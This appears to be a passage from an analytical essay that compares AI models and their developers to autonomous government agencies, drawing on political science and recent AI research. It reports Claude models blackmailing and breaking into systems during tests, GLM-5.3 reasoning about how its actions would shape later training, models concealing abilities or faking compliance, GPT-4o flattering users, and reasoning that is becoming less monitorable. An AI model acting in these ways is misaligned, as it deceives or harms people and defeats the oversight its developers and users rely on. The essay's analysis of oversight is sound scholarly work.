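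A model with gaps in its training may act on goals that nobody chose for it, but those goals may not be coherent. Caughey and colleagues count an agency as autonomous only if people throughout it recognize and endorse its goals. Copies of a model are more alike than any group of rangers, because they are the same software, but a single copy can behave differently from one setting to the next. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. We would hesitate to say that a model has a mission if its behavior depends on a detail like this.

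GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has shown something closer to independent goal formation. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe the behavior in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading records of routine tests for the safety organization Apollo Research, they noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training, although nothing in the tests had mentioned training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future.

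Senior rangers shaped the Service's future by training their successors, and a model that reasons in this way could influence its successors too. GLM-5.3 was protecting the goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning would let a model with bad goals behave well until its training ended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from the model's efforts to earn high scores in training, in which case no one had to intend it. The behavior was only occasional, and they did not show that it changed any later model.

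Researchers disagree less about today's models than about future ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although in controlled experiments some models have concealed their abilities or reasoned about faking compliance. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but was still very worried about later ones. He wrote this before Claude models broke into real systems during tests, though Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in those incidents.

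Agents with no goals of their own could still produce a policy that nobody wanted. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a delegate follows without question. Suppose an office tells one AI agent to reduce the cost of inspections, that agent tells a second to shorten visits, and the second tells a third to skip the slowest laboratory tests. Each instruction looks harmless to the agent that receives it, but the result is that the office no longer tests for a dangerous bacterium. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question such instructions or ask a person, which would make the agents safer but also give them more discretion.

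### Replaceable models, irreplaceable AI

Carpenter's second condition is ability that principals can't easily find elsewhere. A company that dislikes one developer's model can usually switch to another's, much as legislators in the earlier example could switch to a private certifier. But it may become much harder to stop using AI altogether.

Suppose the Food Inspection Office lets an AI agent decide which plants to visit, and the results are 3 away from what the office wants, a loss of 9 in the delegation model. Experienced inspectors could do the job with a loss of 4, so the office takes the job back. If the office instead waits ten years, most of those inspectors will have retired, and working without the agent might mean a loss of 16. The office would then keep an agent it was unhappy with, even though nobody had campaigned for the agent and k was still zero. A rival AI model whose results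 were only 1 away would solve the problem, but rival models would not help if they had all learned the same bias, such as trusting plants that keep tidy records.

By the logic of Gailmard and Patty's model, the expertise might disappear because a young inspector who will spend her career approving an AI agent's choices has little reason to study drains. The office might not notice the loss for years, because the agent would be doing the work.

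The office here could stop using any one AI system but could not do without AI, like a legislature that could dismiss any certifier but still needed certification. AI as a whole would not be quite like an autonomous agency, because it has no director who can threaten to withhold its services. This could change if one developer's models became far more capable than the rest, or if the models learned to act together.

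The danger of depending on an AI also varies with how much people delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a principal who is unsure what an AI knows and wants is right to leave every possible decision to it only if she would share its preferences once she learned what it believes and values. For a limited set of decisions, she can accept considerable disagreement if the AI is better informed or can do things she cannot. An agent that is too lenient toward large packers might still be excellent at planning inspectors' routes, but the office shouldn't let it decide which plants to close.

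Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI's abilities can change which decisions come up. An agent that can watch every plant by camera has to decide whom to watch all day, which no inspector ever had to do. The office could learn little about how the agent would make that choice from its record of planning routes. Their result also doesn't remove the risk that an office could make fifty limited delegations, each sensible at the time, and find that it had delegated nearly everything.

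### Who defended GPT-4o?

The clearest case of people defending an AI model began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before withdrawing it again.

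OpenAI wanted to retire the model and had the right to, but gave way because its customers objected. That comes closer to deference than anything in the data on how people use AI agents. In the delegation model, the customers' objections raised k.

But the users were defending something they enjoyed using, and few were asking OpenAI to let GPT-4o decide anything. In this way they resembled the Civil War veterans who depended on Interior for their pensions. But many users wanted this particular model and would have objected to OpenAI retraining it, so their protest protected its manner more than its judgment.

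The protection also didn't last. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that by then only 0.1 percent of users were choosing the model each day. The small group of devoted users who had made the first withdrawal embarrassing could not prevent this one.

GPT-4o may have won supporters without the years of deliberate effort that Pinchot and Wiley put in, since people tend to like a warm and agreeable model. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Training that rewards whatever users approve of can produce a model with loyal defenders even if neither the model nor its developer is trying to build a coalition.

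Carpenter's third condition requires a much broader coalition than this, and public opinion would make one hard to build. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Politicians who restricted an AI agent would therefore probably not have to fear public anger. People who are concerned about AI in general can still trust a particular system, though, just as voters who dislike the government may admire the Weather Service.

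Businesses could be a more useful coalition. Suppose hospitals, banks and meat packers all ran their operations on one company's agents. They would have different interests and support different political parties, but all of them would lose money if the government suspended those agents, so they might defend the agents even if they didn't much like them.

### No tenure and many copies

Even an AI agent with goals and supporters would be easier to overrule than an agency. A career official who loses the right to appeal a dismissal can still sue, resign publicly or talk to Congress. A model has no job protection, and its developer can change its values or withdraw it in a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

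AI models can be retrained quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to find ways to correct ten kinds of misconduct in other models, including deception and flattery. Each retraining attempt took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Forest rangers' views, by contrast, took much of the 1980s to change, and headquarters hadn't planned the change.

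But AI agents did the correcting. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to solve the same problems, and their methods did worse than the best ones the agents found, though eight hours is short for a research project. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. A developer could therefore control its models very well but depend on other models to do it. The experiment covered failures that public tests can measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that automation is riskier where people must rely on flawed judgment to decide whether a fix has worked.

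Copying also makes overruling a model less risky. When the CDC's scientists leave, their experience goes with them, but a company that retires a model can keep the file. A politician who regretted suspending an AI agent could therefore restore it exactly as it was. On the other hand, an error in a model appears in every copy. If copies of one model inspected every plant, a single error could endanger all of them, whereas a careless human inspector endangers only a few.

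A model also shares its reputation with its developer. Most customers know little about a new model except who made it and how that developer's previous model behaved. When Claude models entered other organizations' systems, Anthropic had to answer for it. A developer can't blame its model as easily as Congress could blame the Post Office, so it has a strong reason to correct the model, though it may also have a reason to play down what went wrong.

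### Is the developer the real counterpart of the agency?

The developer fits Carpenter's account better than the model does in several ways. It outlasts its models. It has its own goals, experts whom governments struggle to hire, and customers and investors who would resist attempts to restrict it. It also has some conceptual power. Anthropic, for example, designed the blackmail test described above and ran it on models from across the industry, so other people now discuss the problem partly in Anthropic's terms. If a legislature disliked how a developer trained its models but did nothing because hospitals and banks relied on them, the developer rather than the model would be autonomous.

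But no legislature created these companies or assigned them a task. They answer to shareholders, boards and customers, and unlike the FDA, they have close competitors. Political scientists already have theories of how large firms influence governments. Calling a developer an agency could also make its power sound more legitimate than it is, since Congress can at least abolish an agency such as the Forest Service.

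A model can do things its developer doesn't want, so it would also be a mistake to treat it as only the developer's instrument. Anthropic, for example, didn't want Claude to blackmail anyone or break into a security company's database. The Forest Service's internal organization may be a better comparison. The developer is like headquarters, the model is like a ranger, and the customers are like the ranchers and loggers he lives among. Headquarters worried that rangers would become too fond of their neighbors, and GPT-4o's flattery was a similar problem.

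In these terms, developers have been moving from manuals toward shared values. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude's earlier constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgment about particular situations. The newer one describes a character, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interprets it as an attempt to build a person. The headquarters Kaufman studied used both methods and later had trouble adapting. Developers may be able to avoid that problem by retraining their models.

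### Discretion granted on purpose

OpenAI's rules now openly give its models discretion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Companies that build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever room is left. An inspector has discretion in much the same way, within the limits set by a statute, an agency's regulations and a supervisor's orders.

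OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what a person "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment." If a user asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out that he may regret it, but it should not act on its prediction that he will change his mind as if he had already done so.

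Several other rules address ways that delegates escape control. A model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should say when it disagrees with a decision. It must not get around a prohibition by giving the forbidden task to another agent. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even if someone says the task is a simulation. That rule would have applied in the Claude incidents if Anthropic had had it.

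By Carpenter's definition, all this is discretion rather than autonomy, because OpenAI can rewrite the Spec whenever it likes. But the Spec does let models influence what their principals want, which is one of the ways agencies became powerful. A model does this whenever it raises considerations that a user has overlooked. One such remark about an email is helpful, but a shared slant in remarks to hundreds of millions of people could change public opinion without the model overruling any user.

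A written grant of discretion also doesn't determine how the models will use it. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is much like the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects.

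### Rules borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures and courts have long had to control agencies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests applying some of the same rules to AI systems that help govern AI. The main rules would work roughly as follows.

| Rule for agencies | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|
| Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | People state the purpose and limits of each delegation |
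| Congress must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance | People decide, or closely direct, matters such as the military use of autonomous AI |
| An agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons | The AI records its reasons and follows a set procedure |
| An agency must announce a proposed rule and respond to comments | People affected can comment, and the AI must take account of what they say |

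In one of Caputo's examples, an AI could research and propose the threshold at which a company must thoroughly test a new model for danger, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. In another, an AI might decide how to assign the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, with human approval for very large changes. The third example is the allocation of computing power, which may need procedural protections like those for public benefits if people come to depend on that computing power.

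The rule about reasons is attractive because the overseer doesn't have to be an expert. A judge who can't tell whether a drug works can still see that the FDA ignored half of the trials. Caputo thinks overseers could eventually do better with AI than with officials, because they could read a model's written reasoning or inspect its internal workings, whereas a court can't inspect an official's thoughts.

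Recent models make part of this harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, the reasons they do write down will be weaker evidence of why they acted. Overseers would have to rely more on inspecting the model itself, which Lindsey's team is trying to make practical.

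Human approval may also mean little if people approve almost everything, as Claude Code's users do with individual actions. Agencies follow these rules partly because anyone they harm can take them to court. If an AI sets safety thresholds inside a company, no court can review its decisions unless a legislature provides for it. Caputo presents the proposals as preliminary and notes that the Supreme Court is reconsidering basic parts of administrative law.

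### Drift or control?

Two works from 2025 give opposite forecasts of where this delegation leads. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that people will lose influence without any AI seizing power. It argues that governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over more of that work, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition will push them to continue handing work to AI, since those that keep people in charge may fall behind.

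This argument relies almost entirely on dependence and does not require the model to have distinct goals or a coalition that admires it. It also includes a point that the comparison with agencies can miss, that officials sometimes protect the public by refusing orders, as postal officials did under Theodore Roosevelt. A president with an obedient AI post office would not have needed those officials' cooperation.

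Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people and institutions to stay in control. They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they can use it well. They also argue that a capable system gains power only if people give it power. Even if its training is imperfect, people can limit it in many ways, such as auditing it, restricting its permissions and building in automatic cutoffs, as engineers do with other machines. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

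The evidence so far partly supports each side. Anthropic tightened its controls after the 2026 incidents, some customers limited their agents, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, all of which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But many firms use agents whose actions they can't fully audit, and the people who are supposed to check each step often don't. Both forecasts also extend beyond 2026, and a world slowly becoming dependent on AI could look well controlled for years.

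The disagreement depends largely on whether organizations will keep the ability to take work back from AI agents, and whether competition will let them pay for it. When an agent can do inspections more cheaply, keeping human inspectors in practice will look like waste in every budget until the agent fails. The Agriculture Department could try to recall the bird flu staff it dismissed by mistake in 2025 because they were still around and knew how to do the work.
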